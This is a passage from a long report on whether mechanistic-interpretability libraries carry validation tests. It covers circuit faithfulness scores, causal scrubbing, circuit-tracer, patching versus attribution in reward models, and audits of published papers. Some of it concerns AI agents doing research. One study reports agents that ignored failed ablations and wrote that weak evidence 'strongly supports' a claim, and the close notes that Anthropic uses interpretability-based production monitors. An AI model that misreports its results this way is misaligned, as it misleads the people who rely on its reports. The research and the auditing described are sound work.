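If the bridge's h₈ agrees with Hugging Face's to within rounding, a badly copied model can't be the cause of a strange result. Users of the older versions couldn't assume such agreement, as the Llama fixes show.

A match with the original doesn't support any particular reading of h₈. The miniature AFMoE model with random weights matched its original perfectly, and a logit lens would still print a list of tokens at every layer. Since the model has learned nothing, those tokens aren't evidence of how it represents language. In the example with tokens A and B, the old attribution code gives the wrong answer on the raw weights, even though they reproduce the original's logits. The same code gives the right answer on the processed model, which can fail a strict comparison of logits because centring shifts them all.

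TransformerLens has begun to test a method as well as its models. In the summer of 2026 it gained a validation test for the Jacobian lens, which the library now includes. The test measures the *kurtosis*, presumably of the scores the lens gives to tokens, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. It checks that kurtosis is higher in the layers where Gurnee and colleagues locate the workspace than in the first third of the same model. It uses the logit lens, run through the same code, as a control, and GPT-2 small as a model that shouldn't show the pattern. The developers also made the loader record which layer each lens targets, so that the library can reject any lens that doesn't target the final layer.

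These checks are sensible, and the controls make the first one much stronger than just looking at readable output. But the first check examines only the pattern of readouts across layers. A lens could pass it and still produce readouts of concepts that the model doesn't use. Only an intervention, such as replacing "spider" with "ant", would reveal that.

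## Circuit libraries and the tests of a proposed mechanism

A *circuit* is a set of model components hypothesized to carry out a particular task. The components can be attention heads, neurons, learned features or *MLPs*, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Many circuits also include *edges*, the connections from one component's output to another's input. Proposing a circuit is a bigger claim than reading a word off a lens, because it covers how several parts work together and implies that the rest of the model hardly matters for the task. Libraries have made circuits much faster to find. Several now include tests for them, though the most demanding test seems to have no maintained implementation.

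### Removing everything outside the circuit

Most researchers test a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how well the model still does the task. For the sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, a convenient measure is how far the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John":

score = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

If the full model's logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than for "John", and the circuit's is 3 higher, the circuit scores 3 / 4, or 75%. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a library for finding and testing circuits, first subtracts the logit difference on an altered prompt from both numbers. If that difference is 1, the score becomes (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 67%.

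The full model always scores 100%, so a high score is informative only if the circuit is small. Even then, a random set of components of the same size might score fairly well. CircuitKIT controls for this by drawing random circuits and reporting how many standard deviations the proposed circuit scores above their average.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their GPT-2 small circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes to the procedure, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

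| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the recipient second | Higher than with the recipient first |
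| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

The choice in the last row can change the result greatly. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit with a good average can still fail on many individual prompts.

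Some choices about how to test a circuit have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions but ablated whole components. Miller and colleagues argue that a test should match the description, so this circuit needs edge ablations at the specified positions. That test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

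For other choices, the right option depends on the research question. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit for recalling which of three sports a player is known for. When they replaced every activation in Pythia 2.8B with its average, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about someone who plays a different sport, accuracy dropped to 0%, because those activations carried evidence for the wrong answer.

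The clearest case is a tiny transformer that other researchers compiled from a known program, so its true algorithm is known. One edge in this model carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information and breaks the model, but replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under the first kind of ablation but not the second.

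Three algorithms for finding circuits automatically had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit in this model and a similar one. Miller and colleagues pointed out that the circuits treated as correct were defined using zero ablation, while the algorithms used values from other prompts. When both used the same ablation, and two of the algorithms were adapted to work on edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. I think this is the paper's most useful result because it shows that two faithfulness scores can disagree without either being wrong.

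### What later benchmarks and libraries changed

Miller and colleagues released their code as a library, AutoCircuit, which works with TransformerLens models and keeps the original check's options of zero, mean and resampling ablation.

Benchmarks instead fix the options. *MIB* (2025) provides standard tasks and metrics for comparing methods that find circuits, with public leaderboards. The highest-scoring methods either estimated each component's importance from gradients or trained a mask over the components. Fixed settings make scores comparable, but the ranking might change under another ablation. A method's high rank on the benchmark's tasks also doesn't validate a circuit it finds for a different task.

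*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes token positions part of the circuit, which improves the trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness in two models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that varies with the data, and reports that none of the methods it compared was consistently less variable than the others. A single run of a circuit-finding function therefore gives little idea of whether a second run would return the same circuit.

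CircuitKIT has the broadest set of tests and runs six kinds with one call: two faithfulness scores, the random control, and checks of whether the circuit reappears on a fresh sample of prompts, survives rewording, and works on a related task. Seth and colleagues count how many of these six kinds other libraries support. By their count, TransformerLens supports none, nnsight partially supports one, and AutoCircuit partially supports two. They chose the six themselves, so CircuitKIT was bound to come first. Their description of TransformerLens is still fair, because it provides none of these tests ready-made, although users can write any of them with it.

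Even CircuitKIT's six tests don't include completeness and minimality, the two from the Redwood Research repository. Both require a search through possible circuits, according to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which proposes formal statistical tests that avoid the search. The search may be one reason completeness and minimality are hard to turn into general functions.

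### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which components matter, but not what they do, so someone could correctly identify every head and still be wrong about the role of each one. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test both the choice of components and their proposed roles.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small program and matches each step to a part of the model. Suppose a model takes three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C does nothing relevant. If this is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation on any input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other.

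Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by making all the replacements it permits at once. It starts at the output and works backwards, choosing a random permitted input for each part and then for each part that feeds into it. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well as before. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it faces a harder test.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The team had already worked out three claims about the model by other means. The model scored 88% when they tested the first two claims together, 84% with the first and third, and 72% with all three, on a scale where 100% is its normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. To test the full hypothesis, the team combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

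The second experiment concerned *induction*, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The standard account of how a two-layer model does this preserved only 35% of the model's performance. After the team let information flow along several additional paths, the figure rose to 86%. The test improved the explanation because the low score led the researchers to look for what they had missed.

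A high causal scrubbing score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is correct. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score well by omitting a part of the model that works against the right answer. Middling scores are hard to interpret too. A few months after publication, a member of the team wrote in the comments that they didn't know what such numbers meant, or whether 50% meant an explanation was mostly correct or basically wrong.

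Redwood Research eventually published its code, along with teaching material. But a member of the team advised readers to write their own version because "using our software is probably more of a pain than it's worth", and at least two people did. AutoCircuit and CircuitKIT, where one would expect to find a maintained version, don't list the method among their tests. Miller and colleagues left out experiments of this kind because the number of paths through a model grows exponentially with its number of layers, which often makes such experiments impractical.

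Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, gave further reasons in a later review: the method is moderately annoying to implement, it makes people's explanations look bad, and the field isn't very focused on validating explanations. The second reason is the most worrying for library designers. A faster implementation would reduce the effort, but researchers would still have little incentive to run a test that their explanations will probably fail. A reply to the review was more favourable and listed several uses on toy models, including one where an earlier explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

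Shlegeris, however, now thinks that faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach, and that researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with practical tasks. On that view, the loss of causal scrubbing matters less than the claims people still make without it.

### A substitute made of features

The circuits in circuit-tracer consist of learned features instead of heads, and they describe a substitute for the model. The method comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's original account. For each MLP, the researchers train a *transcoder*, a second network that predicts the MLP's output from its input while using only a few features at a time:

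features = f(encoder matrix × input + bias)

predicted output = decoder matrix × features + bias

The function f sets most features to zero. Each active feature tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the Spanish language, so a chain of features is much easier to read than a chain of neurons. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, features can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs, which shortens the chains.

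Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives the *replacement model*, which doesn't fully reproduce the original's behavior. For an 18-layer research model, the best version's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To explain one prompt, the method therefore uses a *local* replacement model, which adds back each transcoder's error on that prompt and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation. Its output matches the real model's exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two work the same way. Suppose one part of the real model squares its input and the substitute doubles it. When the input is 3, the real part gives 9 and the substitute gives 6, so the local version adds a fixed correction of 3 to make them match.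 If an intervention raises the input to 4, the real part gives 16 but the corrected substitute gives 8 + 3 = 11.

An equivalence check on the unmodified prompt would pass even though the two models compute different things. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and measure *mechanistic faithfulness*, their term for how closely the two models agree when perturbed, separately.

The corrections appear in the finished graph as *error nodes*. These have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain whatever part of an answer comes from them. Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model completes the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" seems to have little influence. They suspect that the word mainly steered attention, which the graph can't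 show.

### What circuit-tracer includes and what it leaves to the user

Finding a graph with circuit-tracer takes a few lines of code. The library then prunes the graph, displays it, and lets the user label and group features. At release, Anthropic said these graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

Hanna and colleagues mention one score for the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues' *replacement score*, which measures how much of the influence on the output passes through features instead of error nodes. A user can calculate it from the table of edges the library returns. A low score is a useful warning, but a high score shows only that the substitute's features account for the substitute's answer, and the real model may work differently.

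To test a proposed mechanism, the user has to intervene on the model's features. The library can set any feature to a new value and return the resulting logits and the new values of the other features. It offers three procedures, which differ in how far the change may spread through later layers. The developers kept this part of the original research and made it easier for people outside Anthropic to use.

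Hanna and colleagues demonstrate this kind of intervention on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph for Gemma 2 2B contains a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied these features by −4 and raised a group of California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

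This is a proper claim test, and the switch to one particular city is hard to explain if the features have nothing to do with states. But multipliers of −4 and 10 are large, and Hanna and colleagues don't report a control that changes unrelated features by the same amount. The result also doesn't test the individual edges in the graph, because it would look much the same if the Texas features influenced the answer by a different route than the one drawn.

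In the original work, Ameisen and colleagues went further by perturbing features in the real model and comparing the changes in other features, and in the output, with what the graph predicted. Across prompts, the results generally agreed in direction and pattern, "though there are some deviations". Hanna and colleagues describe no library function for this validation. A user could write one with the numbers the library returns, but would have to choose the features, perturbation strengths and controls, and decide how much disagreement to accept.

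Hanna and colleagues also write that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs of many single prompts into a general account of how a model does a task.

The developers have meanwhile added tests of the software. Version 0.3.0, from January 2026, added the option to run models through nnsight, with tests that the results match those of the TransformerLens version. It also included more thorough tests of interventions. Six days later, Hanna and colleagues fixed an error that had inflated the error nodes in some graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Comparing the two versions could not have exposed this error if both used the same wrong formula. The error made the graphs look less complete than they were, which is safer than making them look more complete.

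By default, circuit-tracer still runs on HookedTransformer, the older TransformerLens class whose acceptance tests were among those skipped in June 2026. CircuitKIT also depends on the 2.x series of TransformerLens. An error in HookedTransformer could therefore affect circuits in both libraries.

### Sparse autoencoders move house

*Sparse autoencoders* are closely related to transcoders. They break an activation into a few active features and rebuild the same activation from them, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output. TransformerLens had a class for inserting them into models, HookedSAETransformer, which it dropped in version 2.0. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, the announcement of that version, Meyer lists the class among the features added in the month or so since he became maintainer, then reports that the developers removed it "at the last minute". He directs its users to SAELens,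 a library by Joseph Bloom.

A check could move to a more specialised library in the same way, so its absence from one package is weak evidence that the field has lost it. But the move doesn't show which evaluations users get in the new library, and Meyer doesn't say in the announcement what SAELens tests.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without its features being the ones a researcher wants, so its reconstruction score alone is not enough to judge them. MIB tested whether features matched specific variables in a model's computation, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

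### Interventions as a basic operation

Several libraries have made it much easier to test claims about mechanisms, which is good evidence that turning research code into a library is not simply a loss. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built nnsight so that users could write interventions on any PyTorch model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) designed *pyvene* around the intervention, which users describe in a configuration. Users can also train the intervention's parameters and share the altered model. A researcher who wants to repeat a published patching experiment no longer has to reconstruct someone's hooks from a description.

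The company Goodfire's causalab builds on pyvene. In Goodfire's *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the user first writes a *causal model*, a small program with named variables that might describe how the network solves a task. For multiple-choice questions, one variable could be the position of the correct option. The user then takes the activation thought to hold this position from a prompt where the correct option is third, and copies it into a prompt where the correct option is second. The causal model predicts that the network will now choose the third option.

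Of the maintained tools here, this one is the closest to causal scrubbing. Both start from an explicit hypothesis and swap activations between inputs, though causal scrubbing swaps far more of them at once. The tool also reverses the usual order of work with a lens, where the user starts with a reading and may never write down what would count against it.

The range of ready-made examples is still narrow. In the March 2026 version, Goodfire lists multiple-choice questions as the only current task and marks three others as outdated, including the one about who receives the milk. The checks that run before developers merge a change skip tests that are slow or need a graphics processor.

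Interventions that take little compute can still be wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a correct method of ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small with a simple, unaudited hook from existing code, using a copying task. Both use the same head numbers but act at different points in the layer. The faulty hook presumably acts after the model has mixed the heads' outputs together. The effects measured with the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In GPT-2 small, the activations are 768 numbers wide both before and after the heads' outputs are mixed, so a test that checks only shapes would probably pass either method.

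The choice of measure caused a second problem. GPT-2 small got 0% of the same study's arithmetic questions right, so ablating a head could not lower its accuracy. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that no head mattered. The probability of the right answer would be a better measure because it could still fall.

A library can prevent the first error by giving heads a standard, tested hook, but it can't choose the right measure for every task. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers still often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference data unstated, two years after Miller and colleagues showed how much these choices matter.

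### When attribution and patching disagree

Interventions are slower than reading activations, so it would be convenient if the two gave the same answer. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) checked whether they do for *reward models*, which score the answers of language models during training. A reward model outputs a single number, which is easy to split among components. Each component's *attribution* is the amount it adds directly to the score. Nadaf measured the component's causal effect by patching its activations from a rejected answer into a run on the preferred answer and recording how much the score changed.

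He ranked all 64 attention and MLP components of two reward models by both measures. If attribution predicted causal importance, the correlations between the rankings would be close to 1:

| Type of answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.6 points of reward, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30 points. Nadaf explains that other components can make up for a missing late one, while nothing downstream can recover what an early one provides. The two measures also differ because attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final sum, while patching includes everything that later layers do with it.

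I would not put much weight on the exact correlations, because each comes from a single pair of answers. The preferred and rejected answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs also differ by only 6.4 points on average, so a change of 30 from one component suggests that the patch put the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach. The reward-lens library includes a version of patching that flags such states. Even so, a user who took the attributions as a ranking of causes would be badly misled on any of these pairs. The library makes that mistake harder to make by returning attributions and patching results as different types of object, which users can plot side by side.

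The time required explains why people might skip the second measurement, and probably why Nadaf used so few pairs. On one A100 graphics processor, attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair and patching every component takes about 30 minutes. For all 695 pairs he used elsewhere in the study, attribution would take about two hours per model and patching about two weeks.

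## Whether users still run the tests

Nadaf's timings give people a reason to skip patching, but they don't show that anyone does. The worry about libraries combines three claims: users leave out tests, they do so because the library doesn't include them, and some of their conclusions are wrong as a result.

Researchers could read a representative sample of papers that use these libraries and count how many leave out the tests. Blaming the libraries would also require the same count for papers whose authors wrote their own code, since they may skip the same tests. Comparing papers from before and after a library added a test would be better evidence of the library's effect. An untested finding can still be correct, so learning how many conclusions are wrong would require running the missing tests.

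Nobody appears to have counted how many papers that use a particular lens or library report interventions, controls or baselines, and the existing evidence is indirect.

### Audits of published papers

The closest thing to a count of how many users still run the tests is an audit of interpretability papers in general. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and other methods stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, patching supports a claim about one route through a model only if the patch doesn't also activate another route that is normally idle.

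None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions. None had what Lin and Liu counted as a falsifiability test, though three had a partial substitute. Eight supported a causal claim at least partly with a score such as faithfulness, without clearly separating the score from the assumptions the claim needs.

Despite these figures, the papers may have included tests. Lin and Liu put the paper by Wang and colleagues among the seven with no falsifiability evidence, but its completeness and minimality tests could both have counted against the proposed circuit. Lin and Liu also chose the ten papers by hand. Several of these introduced methods that libraries later packaged, and researchers who develop a method are nearly the opposite of people who use it through a library.

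Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers from their abstracts and basic publication details. Neither coder found a section on assumptions, as expected, since abstracts don't have sections. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. On the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that patching papers do better because earlier work had publicised the ways patching can mislead, but seven abstracts are weak evidence for that explanation.

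Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, audited how researchers choose the token at which they test a sparse autoencoder's feature. They switch the feature off at that token and measure how much the output changes. A feature may be active at a hundred tokens, and by convention they pick the one where it is most active. But two autoencoders trained on the same model often put that peak at different tokens, so a comparison between them may measure the same feature in different places. Noël found five papers that use this kind of ablation. Four didn't state the token in the sections Noël reviewed, and the fifth used a single hand-picked token.

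Noël stresses that such an audit covers what papers report, and that their authors may have applied controls without describing them. A paper can also report tests that its code lacks. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined ten repositories written by human researchers. One, for a method of erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for training probes and for testing the method against attacks, although the accompanying paper reported results from both. In this report's terms, those tests were *never carried over*. Anyone who starts from that repository gets the method without two of the experiments that supported it.

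Noël also documents a wrong conclusion caused by a missing control. In an earlier draft, Noël had concluded that causal importance isn't a property of a feature, because the measured effects varied so much between autoencoders. Noël then measured all six autoencoders at the same tokens. The share of variation that looked like disagreement between autoencoders about particular features fell from 7.6% to about zero on Gemma 2 2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% on Gemma 3 1B. Noël withdrew the conclusion. But Noël had written the measurement code, so this case isn't evidence against libraries.

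Cases like this are hard to collect because few people publish them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a platform for negative results and reproductions that never become papers. It also points to two studies that proposed competing explanations of the same mechanism in a network. At least one explanation needs correcting, but an audit of either study alone might have found nothing missing.

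### How data scientists treated packaged explanations

The best evidence on how people treat a packaged tool comes from outside mechanistic interpretability. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two popular packages that explain predictions. InterpretML fits a model that makes each prediction by adding up a contribution from each input. SHAP divides each prediction of an existing model among the inputs.

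Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a notebook containing census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of the two packages. They had tampered with the data. For a tenth of the high earners, for instance, they had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about the spike. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

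One participant did check the effect of age. The result agreed with SHAP, and the participant gave the highest confidence rating. But the check used the same altered data as the model, so it could only confirm the error. The Tuned Lens tutorial has a similar weakness, since it uses the lens to measure both sides of an ablation.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people to test whether obviously wrong explanations would deter users. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and considered the model just as ready for deployment. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment, and fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores in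 any of the charts represented.

Some participants in the notebook study trusted the packages because other people used them. One reasoned, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right." This attitude would let a library spread without its validation.

However, the study measured trust, not whether anyone skipped a test they would otherwise have run. Interpretability researchers also know their tools better than most data scientists. In the survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Still, the results make it harder to assume that users will spot a bad readout because it looks odd.

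### Good scores from random weights

In mechanistic interpretability, a bad readout may look normal. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on transformers with randomised weights. They then applied the usual quality measures. One, the *automated interpretability score*, uses a language model to describe what activates a feature and checks how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text.

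In many settings, the autoencoders for random transformers scored about as well as those for trained ones, so a high score alone doesn't show that a feature is part of a learned computation. The features may reflect regularities in the text, which even a random network passes along in some form. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but recommend routinely comparing them with a randomised baseline.

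Interventions need such baselines too. Noël describes a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones at causal editing, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. Someone who tested only the trained autoencoder could have reported its result without learning that full training had not improved it.

Automated scores can also change between runs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) recommends repeating the evaluation while varying one factor, such as the random draw of examples, before using the scores to compare autoencoders.

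This evidence shows that users who skip a randomised baseline may see nothing wrong with their results, though not how often users skip it.

### The recipes in nnsight's guide

Many users learn a library by copying its examples. NNsight's guide for AI agents has a section called "Common Patterns", with short recipes for standard experiments. As of April 2026, four of them were:

| Recipe | What the code does | Comparison included |
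|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum | None |
| Logit lens | Prints the top token at each of GPT-2's 12 layers | None |
| Ablation | Sets the output of one MLP to zero | The same prompt without the ablation |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the activation at one layer | None |

The patching recipe saves only the logits from the patched run. The formula that Zhang and Nanda recommend for calculating a patch's effect also requires the logits from both prompts without the patch. Without those, a user can probably tell that a patch worked if it changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but not if it only moves the odds halfway.

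The ablation recipe is better. It runs the same prompt with and without the MLP and averages the absolute differences between the logits. But zeroing almost any MLP changes the logits somewhat, so a user would also need to ablate other components to learn whether this one has an unusually large effect.

In the steering recipe, the vector is labeled a "pre-computed direction" in a comment, but the code fills it with random numbers as a placeholder. Adding a random vector of the same size is the standard control for steering, so someone who replaces the placeholder with a real direction deletes the control. The recipe also has no unsteered run.

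Elsewhere in the guide, a patching example does include a clean baseline. It records which sport the model associates with Shaquille O'Neal before and after a patch from a prompt about the footballer Megan Rapinoe. An agent that searches for "activation patching" instead of reading all 1,900 lines may stop at the recipe and miss this example.

A guide can reasonably teach syntax and leave experimental design to the reader. Extra runs would make each recipe longer and might obscure the part a newcomer needs to see. This reasoning is weaker for AI agents, which may use a recipe as a template for a whole experiment. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do. It would be easy to test whether a library's guide causes agents to omit controls by giving the same agent the same tasks with two versions of the guide, one with controls in its recipes and one without, and counting the controls in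 the resulting experiments.

### AI agents doing interpretability research

Existing evaluations of AI agents are related to whether users still run the tests, but they don't answer that question. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding features for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote test texts, saw which features were active on each, and submitted one feature per concept. They often designed useful contrasts, such as checking a candidate against English text about Portuguese, but frequently misread the measurements.

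The benchmark then steered the model with each submitted feature. A second model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expressed the concept, and Tan and colleagues calculated:

steering score = 100 × (rating with the feature − higher control rating) / 4

The two controls were an unsteered run and a run with a random direction of the same size. Negative results counted as zero. The best agent scored 31.47, which was about 1.3 points better than the stronger control. Features chosen by human experts scored 57.75, or about 2.3 points better than that control. The agents came much closer to the experts at picking features active only on the right texts, where the best agent scored 92.91 and the experts scored 98.92.

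Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in causal validation. But the benchmark supplied the controls, so its scores don't measure whether agents would have thought of them. They describe an interface that returned activations but gave the agents no way to steer, while some of the expert features came from a public list of features for steering. The gap may therefore be due more to the interface than to the agents. It suggests what any researcher can miss when their tool only reads activations.

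Bai and colleagues evaluated 30 complete projects, 20 by AI agents and the ten human repositories. Their automated evaluator reran the code and went through a checklist. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates are high partly because the evaluator ran three times and a project had to pass every time. Bai and colleagues discuss checks that include statistical significance, effect size and whether the evidence justifies the conclusion, but they don't give a separate rate for missing controls.

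Two of the agents' projects had a different problem. The agents ran a relevant test and then ignored the result, which a library can't prevent by including more tests. One agent studied how a model handles unanswerable questions and proposed a circuit for it. Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, but the agent still claimed that the circuit was important. Another agent tried to reproduce the GPT-2 circuit from Wang and colleagues. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, but the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was recalling the published result.

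The case study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks with almost no help. But a human expert's main criticism of one project was that it generalised too far from limited experiments.

### How an audit could count missing tests

A proper audit would start with a random sample of papers that use each tool. Some of these papers won't cite the tool, so the auditors should also search for code repositories that list it as a required package. They would compare the sample with papers from the same years that use similar methods with custom code.

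The auditors would then classify each main claim as exploratory or causal. "The lens ranks 'Paris' first after layer 8" is exploratory because it describes a readout, which a paper may offer as a lead for further work. "GPT-2 retrieves the capital by layer 8" is causal. For each causal claim, the auditors would record whether the paper reports an intervention, an unaltered baseline and a matched control such as a random direction. They would also look for each test in the code, since a paper may report a test that its repository lacks or omit one that the repository contains.

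This method has a precedent in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026). All the auditors first read the same paper and refined their definitions. Two of them then independently read each remaining paper and resolved their disagreements. Among other things, they recorded whether a study compared its method with a random predictor, which is much like checking whether a steering experiment included a random direction.

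Clear definitions would matter a great deal. Lin and Liu's two coders agreed on the type of claim in the abstract for 80% of papers, but on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57%. Coders should find it easier to agree on whether a paper includes a random-direction ablation.

Suppose the auditors read 100 papers that use a library and find that 30 make a causal claim without an intervention. With p for the observed share, n for the number of papers and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for the true share is:

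(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.319 ± 0.092) / 1.038

≈ 0.22 to 0.40

The true share could therefore plausibly be from 22% to 40%. This range is narrow enough to show that the omission is common, but comparing two groups takes many more papers. If 20 of 100 papers with custom code had the same omission, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 22, so the auditors couldn't rule out that the library made no difference. With 400 papers in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 16 points.

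Even a clear difference could have a cause other than the library. If newcomers prefer libraries and also run fewer tests, papers that use libraries will report fewer tests whatever the libraries contain. Comparing papers written with the same library before and after it adds a test would help, though the field's habits may change over the same period.

The auditors would have to run the missing tests on the 30 papers to learn how many conclusions are wrong. If three findings failed, the failure rate would be 10%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 26%. The auditors should also rerun the tests in some of the papers that did report them, because a few of those findings would probably fail too.

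Reviewing research repositories would be slow but feasible. Bai and colleagues' human reviewers often needed more than 3.35 hours for one human-written repository, including rerunning the code and trying the findings in new settings. At 3.35 hours per review, two reviewers per paper would spend 670 hours on 100 papers. The automated evaluator took about an hour per repository, and its judgments matched the humans' more than 80% of the time, so it could be used for a first pass.

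### Exploration and custom code

One objection to such an audit is that exploration needs no causal test. Researchers use lenses to find ideas worth testing, and demanding an intervention for every readout would slow them down for little benefit. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved Jacobian lens called the J++ lens. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat the contents of that page like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. An audit that counted every untested readout as a failure would be unfair to work like this, so it is important to distinguish exploratory claims from causal ones.

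A label on a web page doesn't necessarily stay with the software, though. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released code, fitted lenses and an interactive demonstration, and they describe the J++ lens as a drop-in replacement for the original. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and combines these into one matrix per layer. In their evaluations, it revealed the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. But its matrices differ from the ones Gurnee and colleagues tested with their swaps, and a user who changes lenses in an existing script may overlook this.

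The stronger objection to blaming libraries is that researchers who write their own code also leave out tests, as in Noël's earlier draft and the concept-erasing repository. But custom code doesn't always have fewer checks. The beginner who rebuilt the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 added a control for token frequency. The evidence so far doesn't show whether libraries make omissions more common, less common or neither. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports that even when circuit researchers do run tests, their evidence can change depending on which defensible analysis they choose.

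### Monitors and investigations

Interpretability tools now have uses in which a mistake could do more harm than a wrong claim about how GPT-2 recalls capitals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved towards work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

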